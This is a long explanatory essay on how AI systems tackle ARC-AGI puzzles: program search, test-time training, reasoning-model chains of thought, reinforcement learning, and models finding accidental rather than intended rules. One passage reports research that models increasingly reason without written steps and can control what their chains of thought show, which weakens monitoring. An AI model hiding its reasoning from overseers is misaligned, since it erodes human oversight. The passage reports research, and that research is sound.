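The last two systems started from the same open model, but their scores differ by 30 points. They also compressed and trained it differently, so the agents and the refiner don't account for the whole gap. Still, the gap shows how much a fixed model's score can depend on how a system uses it. The second row also supports this. Nguyen and Trinh raised that model's score from 26.81% to 44.03%, and attribute most of the gain to the inference procedure, including better use of the time limit and the program check.

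These agents work very differently from enumeration. Each one uses thousands of tokens on a program and reads the result before writing the next.

### Predicting the grid directly

A system can also predict the output grid directly, without writing a program. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this "transduction" and call inferring a program "induction". They trained the same kind of network on the same problems for each method, and the two versions solved different tasks. Induction did better at exact computation and at combining several concepts, while transduction did better on fuzzier visual patterns.

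Direct prediction is far more likely to succeed than blind guessing because the network has learned which colors are likely in each cell. But even a small error rate per cell adds up over a whole grid. If a network gets each cell right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 100-cell grid correctly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per cell, that rises to 90%. Direct prediction also produces no program to run on the examples, so the system needs another way to tell whether an answer is right.

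Test-time training deals with both problems. The system hides one of the task's example outputs, trains the network to predict it from the remaining pairs, and repeats this for each of the other examples. It also rotates, reflects and recolours the whole task to create more training examples. Then it predicts the test output for many altered versions of the task, reverses the alterations, and favours the answers that appear most often.

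The ARChitects, a team in the 2024 contest, used this method to score 53.5% on the private set of ARC-AGI-1, as Nguyen and Trinh recount. The best brute-force entry scored 40% on the same set. The method still searched, but over answer grids instead of programs. The team's solver explored every grid whose probability stayed above a cut-off, then ranked these grids by how likely they remained when it transformed the task. With a cut-off of 10%, for instance, at most ten grids can qualify.

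In *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*, N8python reports results for a much smaller network, with 50 million parameters. Like GridCoder's network, it did poorly on its own, solving 9% of the public evaluation tasks with one guess each. Its score rose about fivefold, to 47.75%, with test-time training, 128 candidates from altered versions of each task, and two final answers per task.

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in 2025, has about 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft of the answer and a hidden state that serves as working memory. The same network repeatedly updates both, and training compares successive drafts with the correct grid. The refinement loop runs inside the network, with no written program to revise. The model reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

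mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got nearly the same results without the recursion. This ordinary eight-layer transformer started from random weights and trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The 67 cents cover all the training as well as the answers, whereas the usual costs for language models leave out the training.

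Three of mvakde's experiments help to explain the 44%:

- The model learns a separate set of numbers, an embedding, for each task. Without these embeddings, the score fell to 24%.
- It represents each cell's position in a way that preserves the layout of the grid. When mvakde replaced this with a single position along a line of text, the score also fell to 24%.
- It trains on the example pairs of all the tasks together, including the tasks it will have to solve. When it trained on each task separately, the score fell to 20%.

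The last result limits the comparison with people, who can solve one puzzle without studying the examples of hundreds of others. When critics accused mvakde of training on the test, mvakde replied that the model never sees the hidden test outputs and that any solver may use a task's examples. That is correct under ARC's rules, but more than half of the score depends on seeing many tasks at once.

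The embeddings also complicate the claim that the recursive model is tiny. It too stores learned numbers for individual tasks, more than 100 million by mvakde's count, compared with the 7 million parameters that do the processing. mvakde says this makes the model more like a lookup table. However, the model can't look up the answer, because the stored numbers still have to work on a test input that was not among the examples.

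CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, avoids the objection about other tasks. It trains a network from scratch on a single puzzle, using no other data, and looks for the network that gives the shortest description of the puzzle. This is the minimum description length principle again, with network weights in place of a program. ARC Prize reports scores of 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

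### Is program search necessary?

ARC Prize describes the small networks as doing something close to program search, in which training shapes the weights into a program for the task. This is true in the broad sense that a trained network turns inputs into outputs, but in that sense every trained solver does program search, so the description doesn't distinguish between methods. Training also works quite differently from enumeration, because an error in training indicates how to adjust every weight at once, whereas a failed program in a blind search shows only that it failed.

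Solving a large part of ARC-AGI-1 does not require program search in the narrower sense of proposing explicit programs and running them. mvakde's model scored 44% on the public evaluation tasks for less than a dollar, not far below the 50% that Greenblatt got from thousands of Python programs per task.

Small networks do much worse on ARC-AGI-2, though extra preparation helps. NVARC won the 2025 contest with 24.03% on the private set. According to NVIDIA, the team used large models beforehand to generate practice puzzles, so that small models only had to recognise and adapt patterns during the contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard by December 2026.

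Training on more puzzles doesn't automatically help. Nguyen and Trinh generated almost 96,000 tasks from 12,000 distinct rules in a DSL, but none of the grid models they trained on these tasks beat the one they had trained on 1,920 real tasks. The rules a computer assembles from primitives may be too unlike the rules people invent for ARC.

The gap between these grid models and Frieder's 87.22% doesn't isolate the effect of writing programs, because Frieder also used a far more capable language model. Symbolica (2026), a company that builds coding agents, ran a closer comparison on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation set, testing the same models with plain chain of thought and as agents that could run code and delegate work to other agents.

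| Model | Chain of thought | Coding agents | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% | 70.27% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | 30% |

The gain in points shrank as the models improved, but the agents removed a similar share of the failures each time, so running code remained useful even for the strongest model. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79% of the tasks without running any program. If it did so by program search, the search must have happened within the model's reasoning.

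## Whether a chain of thought is a program search

In ARC Prize's December 2024 announcement of o3's scores, Chollet explained how a reasoning model might search for programs without writing any code. He regards ordinary language models as stores of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt calls up one of these programs, and the model applies it. That is enough for familiar tasks, but a new task requires a new combination of old programs. Chollet thought earlier language models could not make such combinations but the o-series could.

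Chollet described o3's core mechanism as "natural language program search and execution within token space". In his account, the programs are chains of thought, which are written instructions that the model itself carries out. The system explores many possible chains and abandons some, perhaps much as DeepMind's AlphaZero explores moves in a board game. A second model, an evaluator, "presumably" judges which chains are worth continuing. Chollet said that he was speculating. He seems to have thought of o1 the same way, since Metacast's chapter headings for his interview that month include one on o1's "natural language program generation".

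OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes o1 more simply, as a large language model trained with reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one wasn't working. When OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from scaling up that training. His statement, quoted in *o3 oh my*, mentions neither a tree search nor an evaluator.

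In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called the comparison with AlphaZero misguided. He thought people had seen how much o3's answers cost and wrongly looked for something more elaborate than a single language model writing text. He admitted making the same mistake about o1 a few months earlier.

### Four processes called search

Some of this disagreement is about the word "search", which people use for at least four different processes. The task in which a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch can illustrate them all.

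In a tree search, a program outside the model manages several unfinished chains of thought. An evaluator scores them, and the program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. It might drop a chain that begins "the red object always moves down" before the model finishes it.

Sampling with a vote is much simpler to implement. The model attempts the puzzle many times, starting from scratch each time with no information from its other attempts, and a few lines of code pick the most common answer.

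A model can also try ideas and abandon them within one chain of thought. For example, it might write that the red object moves down, notice that the second example contradicts this, and try something else. No outside program is involved, and each new idea can take account of all the earlier failures.

Finally, the trial and error can take place during training. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Afterwards, the model may propose the right rule for a new puzzle immediately. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) that o1's search happened during training, and that at test time o1 just writes one long chain.

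If a system relied on only one of these processes, its results should look roughly like this:

| Process | Tokens used | Likely errors | Effect of allowing only one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search run by outside code | Many, largely on chains that the code drops | The evaluator rejects the right idea | Large loss if the branching stops too |
| Many samples with a vote | In proportion to the number of samples | A common wrong answer wins the vote | Less reliable answers |
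| Trying ideas within one chain | More on puzzles that need more attempts | The model accepts a wrong idea or runs out of room | None, because one sample contains the whole search |
| Search during training | Few | A confident wrong answer to an unfamiliar puzzle | Small loss |

Real systems can combine them. A vote over 1,024 chains may include many in which the model backtracked, and the model may have learned to backtrack by trial and error during training.

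### What o3's tokens show

Chollet thought that o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle because it had to explore an enormous number of paths. Lambert estimated the token count from the price of about $5,000 per puzzle. At o1's rate of $60 per million tokens, that would buy some 80 million tokens, far too many for a single chain. But ARC Prize had reported 1,024 samples per puzzle, which works out to about 78,000 tokens per sample. ARC Prize's published token counts give about 56,000 per sample. One model can write a chain of that length, so many ordinary samples and a vote would explain the whole cost.

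Independent samples should also have the same average length however many the system draws. This held for the semi-private tasks in the earlier table of o3-preview's results. On the public tasks, however, the published totals work out to about 46,000 tokens per sample in the smaller run and 23,000 in the larger one. ARC Prize doesn't explain the difference in its post. The larger run could have used fewer tokens per sample because its chains shared their opening steps, as in a tree search, but a limit on length or a different method of counting could also explain the lower figure.

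OpenAI's results for o1 show how much a single sample can do. These are its scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students:

| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Voting added between 4 and 12 points, while replacing GPT-4o with o1 added 65 points without voting. On a set of graduate-level science questions, voting raised o1's score by less than a point. OpenAI did use a kind of evaluator, a learned scoring function that raised o1's AIME score to 93% by ranking 1,000 samples. But it ranked alternative solutions to the same problem, and o1 scored 74% without it.

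These scores can't rule out a tree search hidden inside each "sample". Better evidence against a hidden search is that other developers have obtained similar behaviour without one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced o1's long chains of thought in its R1 model using reinforcement learning, as Wen, Liu and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025).

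OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also compares search by outside code with what a model does on its own. It tests two systems on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. One, o1-ioi, was a version of o1 with further training in coding. For each part of a problem, outside code sampled 10,000 programs from o1-ioi, grouped those that gave the same outputs on 256 test inputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem. This scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 programs chosen at random. The gold medal threshold was about 360.

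The other system was o3, which scored 396 with the same limit on submissions. OpenAI drew only 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most compute. o3 did much of the checking inside its chain of thought. When a fast solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both and compared their outputs. In one example, it tested them on random strings of up to four letters. According to OpenAI, this strategy emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone designing it. Since o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the checks inside the chain.

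Outside code can still help a reasoning model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes using grouping and ranking much like o1-ioi's to reach a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly generates and corrects solutions. In both cases, developers added the search to a model that could already reason.

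Melanie Mitchell first described o3's 1,024 samples per puzzle as "brute-force compute". In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* she replaced the term with "heuristic search", because a trained model generates each chain intelligently. She also wrote that people outside OpenAI didn't know whether Chollet or Lambert was right. The published figures favour Lambert on the narrower question of whether o3 uses a tree search or an evaluator to steer the chains, since they can all be explained without either. But Chollet's broader idea could still be right, because a model that proposes and tests rules within a single chain is also searching for a program in some sense.

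### A chain of thought beside an enumerator

How much such a chain has in common with brute-force search depends on which part of the search one compares.

Johan Sokrates Wind wrote all 42 functions that Icecuber combines. A language model's primitives are instead concepts it learned from human text, and there is no fixed list of them. Like the people who described shapes as having "tails", it can invent a description for an unfamiliar puzzle. But words are less exact than functions. "Move towards the blue object" doesn't specify what happens if the blue object is diagonally above the red one, so the model may carry out the same instruction differently in two examples.

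The order of the candidates differs even more. Icecuber works through its short chains of functions in much the same order for every puzzle. A language model starts with whatever its training makes likely for this puzzle, and each failed idea affects the next one. If "down" fails because the object moved left in the second example, the model can go straight to rules about direction. But an enumerator with enough time will test every program up to its depth limit, while a language model can return to an idea it has already rejected or never think of the right one.

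A chain of thought also contains far fewer candidates than Icecuber's ten million pieces, especially if the model writes out its checks. If a rule takes 20 tokens and checking it takes one token per cell for three 10 by 10 grids, each candidate takes 320 tokens, so one of o3-preview's 56,000-token samples has room for only 175 candidates.

Chollet also stressed that an enumerator runs its programs, which establishes for certain whether they reproduce the examples. A model that reasons in English has to generate both the result and the assessment of whether it is right. As with Berman's English instructions, a mistake in carrying out a correct rule can make the rule look wrong. If a model averages one error per thousand cells, it would reject a correct rule 26% of the time when checking it on three 10 by 10 grids.

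This difference disappears when a model can run code. In the programming contests, o3 ran programs, including a brute-force solver, and saw the results while it was still reasoning. The coding agents in the previous section do the same for ARC puzzles. Chollet's description of a search that makes no contact with reality therefore applies to models that work only in text.

Brute-force search also has a clear stopping rule: it ends when a program fits every example or time runs out. A chain of thought ends when the model starts its final answer, and learned habits determine when that happens. The model may stop after checking one of three examples, or keep rechecking a correct rule. Chollet expected o3's ability to generate and judge programs to depend on expert-labelled chains written by people. But OpenAI said, in a statement Lambert quotes, that a model trained by reinforcement learning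 on its own chains could do even better than one trained on human chains.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Chollet's account implies that the o-series can do something that earlier language models could not. Researchers have tested a similar claim on smaller open models by comparing each model before reinforcement learning (the base model) and after it.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* samples is correct. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning with tens or hundreds of samples. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 samples.

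A hypothetical example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of its samples. Training raises its success rate to 50% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other. With one sample per problem, the average score rises from 1% to 25%. With 256 samples per problem, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each one, but the trained model can still solve only one.

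Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the base model's rare successes common without adding new ways of reasoning. In a check of only two problems, the base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own most likely ones. By contrast, they found that a small model DeepSeek had trained on chains written by its stronger R1 model beat its own base model at every number of samples they tried, so training can add new abilities.

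Wen and colleagues replied that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. They therefore counted a sample as correct only if another language model judged its reasoning correct too. Yue's team had tested DAPO-Qwen-32B on the 2024 AIME and found that its base model overtook it given enough samples. Wen's team tested the same two models by the stricter measure, and the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 samples on both the 2024 and 2025 exams.

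They also showed why training that rewards only the final answer can still improve the reasoning. Suppose 10 out of 100 chains are sound and 90% of those reach the right answer, while 20% of the faulty chains get there by luck. The model then earns 9 rewards for sound chains and 18 for faulty ones, an average success rate of 27%. The training method strengthens chains that do better than average and weakens the rest, so the share of sound chains grows even though faulty chains earn more rewards in total. This can fail if the model has a bad habit that produces right answers more often than sound reasoning does.

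Luck can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved from a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of them. The curves also crossed in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. But Wen and colleagues cite one team whose trained model kept its lead on programming problems, and another that found new patterns of reasoning after longer training. Wen's stricter measure showed no gain on the science and mathematics questions where Yue's base model had led. The effect probably depends on how long and how varied the training is, and neither team tested a model trained at anything like the scale of o3.

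Backtracking, or abandoning a failed idea, may also come from the base model. Yue and colleagues found long, reflective chains among the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems, and they cite several studies that trace such behaviour to base models. Reinforcement learning can make it more frequent. When Lambert's team trained their Tülu 3 model for much longer than was useful, with rewards only for correct outcomes, phrases like "wait, let me check that" began to appear several times in one chain. However, the model may write such a phrase without going on to check anything.

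OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the company's reasoning models in terms closer to Yue's conclusion than to Chollet's. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he recalls early results that suggested a way of "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought". In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that methods for building AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

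If that is right, a base model can already combine old ideas in new ways, but does so too rarely to be useful. Reinforcement learning then does in advance much of the searching that the base model would need at test time. In the invented case above, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% reduces the average number of attempts from 100 to 2, a gain of 5.6 bits of guidance by the measure in the previous section. The trained model is therefore less like a brute-force searcher than the base model, even if it can't solve any extra problems.

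### Reasoning without visible text

Outsiders have had to infer most of this without reading the o-series models' reasoning. OpenAI showed users a model-written summary of o1's chain of thought instead of the raw text. A summary can leave out abandoned ideas or make a disorderly chain look like a methodical search.

By late 2026, even the full text of a chain of thought was becoming a less complete record of a model's reasoning, because models were increasingly solving hard problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning more accurate text prediction. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can make models better at controlling what appears in their chains of thought.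 *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning.

A looped transformer would take unseen steps more easily, because it passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next token and so can do more work per token. draganover cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is built this way.

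Chollet places the search in "token space", so his account can't cover a problem that a model solves without writing anything down. The model might have searched internally, or its training might have let it answer without searching, and the text would look the same in both cases. On the puzzle with the red and blue objects, a model could test and reject "move down four squares" internally, then write only that the red object moves until it touches the blue one. Another model could have the rule from the start and still write out two wrong guesses first, because training rewarded chains with that pattern.

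## Whether models find the intended rule

A solver can reach the right grid through the wrong rule. In one puzzle, the input is a line of coloured cells and the output is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed a different rule: find the colours that occur least often, sort them by their colour codes, and return the second smallest. This rule fits every example and happened to give the right test answer, so it gets the same score as the intended rule under ordinary ARC scoring.

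In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell argues that a major purpose of abstraction is to generalise. Her example is a neural network that had learned to play Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played much worse. It had apparently learned responses to particular arrangements of pixels without learning the concept of a paddle.

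Mitchell suggests testing ARC solvers on variants of a puzzle, on other puzzles about the same concept, and in other domains, and checking how well they explain their reasoning. On a single ARC task, a solver shows evidence of abstraction if it can state the intended rule, apply it to altered versions of the task, and keep using it when the presentation changes. No single test is conclusive, because a model may state one rule and use another, and a solver that has found the rule can still make mistakes when filling in a large grid.

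### The rules behind the answers

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to give their rule as well as the output grid. The team, which includes Mitchell, used ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480. The models attempted each test grid separately, with one guess.

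The models were OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They received the grids as rows of numbers or as images, and in some runs they could write and run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images.

The researchers compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind. They classed a rule as intended if it captured the designers' abstraction, as "correct-unintended" (accidental, for short) if it fitted the examples in some other way, and as incorrect if it failed on the examples. Classifying rules this way takes judgement, but when four of the researchers independently classified 192 rules, pairs agreed 85% of the time on average.

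The table covers runs at medium reasoning effort with Python. The last four columns show the rules behind the right grids only.

| Solver | Right grids | Intended | Accidental | Wrong | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
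| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Given the puzzles as text, o3 slightly outscored people, but 27% of its correct grids came with an accidental or wrong rule. For people, the figure was 7%, or 9% if unclear rules are left out. The earlier study didn't collect people's rules for wrong grids, so the comparison covers only the grids each solver got right.

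With text and Python, o3 got 117 grids wrong. By the published percentages, it had stated the intended rule for 11 of them, an accidental rule for 61 and a wrong rule for 42. Over all 480 grids, o3's intended rules led to the right grid 96% of the time and its accidental rules 55% of the time. An accidental rule therefore makes a wrong grid much more likely, even though a single test grid often doesn't reveal it.

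The same arithmetic changes the comparison between models. o3 stated the intended rule for 275 grids and Claude for 276, although o3's score was 20 points higher. About half of o3's lead came from carrying out intended rules more reliably, and the other half from accidental rules that happened to work. (Claude also lost about four points by writing grids in the wrong format.)

### What more effort and coding tools changed

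Beger and colleagues ran o3 on the text puzzles at two levels of effort, with and without Python. These are the shares of all 480 test grids, again worked out from their percentages:

| o3 on text | Right grids | Intended rule | Accidental rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68% | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Low effort, Python | 68% | 48% | 28% | 21% |
| Medium effort | 77% | 55% | 28% | 17% |
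| Medium effort, Python | 76% | 57% | 29% | 14% |

Without Python, more effort raised o3's score by nine points but hardly changed its share of intended rules. It mostly replaced wrong rules with accidental ones. A longer search with a weak preference for the intended rule would produce this result, since more attempts find more rules that fit. But with Python, more effort raised the share of intended rules from 48% to 57%. These figures come from single runs, and when the researchers repeated part of the experiment three times, a model's rule for a given grid fell into the same class every time in only about 55% of cases.

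Python made a much bigger difference with images. At medium effort it raised o3's score from 5.6% to 29.2%, largely because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grid. Claude and Gemini gained less than two points each. All three models understood more of the image puzzles than they solved. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the test grids and Gemini for 23.5%, about four times its score. Many of the wrong answers had the wrong dimensions or misplaced objects.

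Many accidental rules relied on the numbers that encode colours. In a puzzle about "above and below", o3 recoloured cells according to which colour had the larger number. Other rules substituted a different property for the intended concept. Asked about the bottom shape in an overlapping stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. A few rules were long algorithms, such as the five steps o3 wrote to extract one copy of a repeating pattern by deleting the background and finding the shortest repeating block in each direction. Beger and colleagues think such rules appear when a model runs out of simpler patterns to try.

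People given rows of numbers might have used the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. The models may also have used rules other than the ones they stated, though the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

o3 could often find the intended rule without reliably settling on it. It stated that rule in at least one of the four text settings for 86% of the test grids, compared with 57% in its best single setting. A solver that enumerates programs has the same difficulty when several of them fit the examples.

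### Newer models on altered puzzles

Beger and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, after replacing the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". This change leaves every rule about shapes and positions intact. Over two runs, the average score fell from 79% to 65% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, and from 23% to 15% on that of ARC-AGI-2. They take this as a sign that the model has overfitted to the usual digits, though strings of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read.

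In Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, the tests ask for other uses of a rule. After seeing a task's examples, a model must:

- write a Python program for the rule;
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it;
- invent a new pair that does;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63–89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in the normal way, but passed all five tests on 21–58%. On 50 new tasks, they passed all five on 1–8%.

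Requiring a solver to pass all five tests lowers its score. A solver with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five on 59% of tasks. There are also no human scores on the five tests for comparison. The models' mistakes are still informative, because on the new tasks they accepted 47–71% of the wrong outputs that people had made, and such outputs often come from a related but mistaken reading of the rule.

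Beger and colleagues also found that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. They looked at cases in which a model's program reproduced the examples and the test, but the model's own answer to another test was wrong. On the public tasks, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a program that is right on every test must disagree with a wrong answer. The model also answered each test in a new conversation, without seeing its program, so it may have inferred a different rule the second time. The 21% of cases in which the two agreed may be more informative, because a program that produces the same wrong answer has probably captured an accidental rule.

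In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) checked for accidental rules by adding test grids. They generated 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, based on the ConceptARC concepts. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

Qwen must have failed to find the intended rule on many puzzles, because slips alone would not explain why it got only 63% of all the grids right. A model that found every rule but got one grid in seven wrong would show a similar gap, completing all ten grids on about 21% of puzzles, but it would get 86% of all the grids right.

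More examples helped a much smaller network, VARC, which Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten test grids on 2% of puzzles when given three examples per puzzle, and on 58% when given 24. Extra examples eliminate rules that fit only by coincidence, but here they also gave the network eight times as much training data.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen's internal state after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared the state for each puzzle with the states for two others, one that used the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and one that used a different operation. The state for the same-operation puzzle was closer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For puzzles that shared a concept, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%. The model's internal grouping therefore resembles the list of operations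 in a DSL more than the designers' list of concepts. Nobody has shown that the model uses this grouping to solve the puzzles.

### Errors in reading the grid

A model can also fail by misreading the grid or miscopying it into its answer. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, Mikel Bober-Irizar (anokas) sorted the public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their examples. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells. The early version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024 coped with up to perhaps 4,096 cells. Human success rates did not depend on size in this way.

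Most ARC tasks have around 1,000 cells in their examples. Once a model can handle more cells than that, it will suddenly solve many more tasks, even if it has become no better at finding rules.

Larger tasks might also have harder rules, so Bober-Irizar enlarged some tasks by duplicating every row and column. The smaller model o1-mini had solved 39 of the originals on its first try in his test, but it solved only 8 of those 39 when they were enlarged. Some failures were to be expected on a retest, because the 39 came from 57 tasks that o1-mini had solved in an earlier test. At that 68% rate, however, it would have solved about 27 of the enlarged tasks.

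The format of the input explains part of this. A language model reads a grid row by row, so two cells that touch vertically may be 60 tokens apart. In Bober-Irizar's earlier work, older models scored up to twice as high when they could also try the grid column by column. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that images preserve the layout but can blur the boundaries between cells.

These results favour Nathan Lambert's account of o3, as one language model writing text, over an account in which it finds programs and executes them exactly. A program that works on a 3 by 3 grid is just as accurate on a 30 by 30 one, whereas a model that writes out each cell has more chances to make a mistake on the larger grid. The results also suggest that part of o3's large improvement came from handling longer inputs, rather than from the new ability to combine old programs that Chollet attributed to it. They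 can't rule out Chollet's account of o3 as a natural-language search, because in that account the model carries out its own instructions and could make the same mistakes.

Poor perception doesn't explain every error, though. On ConceptARC's text puzzles, o3 stated the intended rule for only 11 of its 117 wrong grids, so it rarely found the rule and then miscopied the answer. Misreading an example may have led it to some of the wrong rules, but for more than half of the wrong grids, the rule it stated fitted all the examples.

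Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, separated perception from reasoning in models that work from images. One model described each image in words without seeing the others, and then a model used the descriptions to help solve the puzzle. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-style puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8% to 20%. With descriptions by the stronger models o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, its score reached 32–33%.

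The researchers attributed about 80% of the failures they inspected to perception. But they classified each failure by the first step that went wrong, so they counted a misread grid as a perception failure even if the model would also have missed the rule. The inspected failures came from older models, GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5. Working alone, o1 scored 52%, well above what GPT-4o scored when it used o1's descriptions. This suggests that reasoning mattered too, unless o1 had seen the puzzles in training, as Wang and colleagues suspect.

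### What the models had already seen

The early o3 was trained on 300 of the 400 public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training when it announced the scores. The weaker o3 that OpenAI later released was not trained on those tasks, but comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of that training. They also differ in model and compute, as described earlier, and ARC Prize notes that the released o3 could read images and had further training for chat.

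People discussing the result online disagreed about whether the training mattered. Critics said ARC is supposed to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar kind of problem from first principles, and that practice turns it into a test of applying learned rules. They also thought it unfair to compare o3 with general models that had not practiced, and asked why OpenAI had not published a score for o3 without that practice.

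Defenders replied that a public training set is meant for training. They argued that each hidden task has its own rule, so solving 300 others doesn't reveal the answer, and that people also practise before most valuable work. The previous contest champions had trained much more heavily on ARC without drawing the same complaint. Critics answered that nobody mistakes those specialised systems for general intelligence, whereas readers do compare o3 with other general models. OpenAI staff said that ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that the final model had no extra tuning for ARC.

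OpenAI followed the rules when it trained o3 on 300 ARC tasks, as its defenders say, but the critics are right that this makes the score hard to compare with those of models that had not practised. Neither point shows how o3 solved the hidden tasks. Practice could teach a model which kinds of rule ARC's author tends to use, which would help it pick the intended rule when several fit the examples. Johan Sokrates Wind gave Icecuber a similar advantage when he based its primitives on 100 tasks he had solved by hand.

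Later models probably learned about ARC without any deliberate practice. ARC Prize (2025) gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, with no mention of ARC or of colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. A random guess at both colours, from the ten ARC uses, would be right one time in 90. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data is well represented in the model's training, but could not tell whether Google had included it on purpose or how much it helped.

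A hidden test set protects against memorised answers, but if its tasks resemble the public ones, a model can still benefit from having learned what ARC rules are usually like. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq, a company that builds refinement loops, saw many models do much worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. Exposure to the public tasks is a likely reason, though the two sets may also differ in difficulty.

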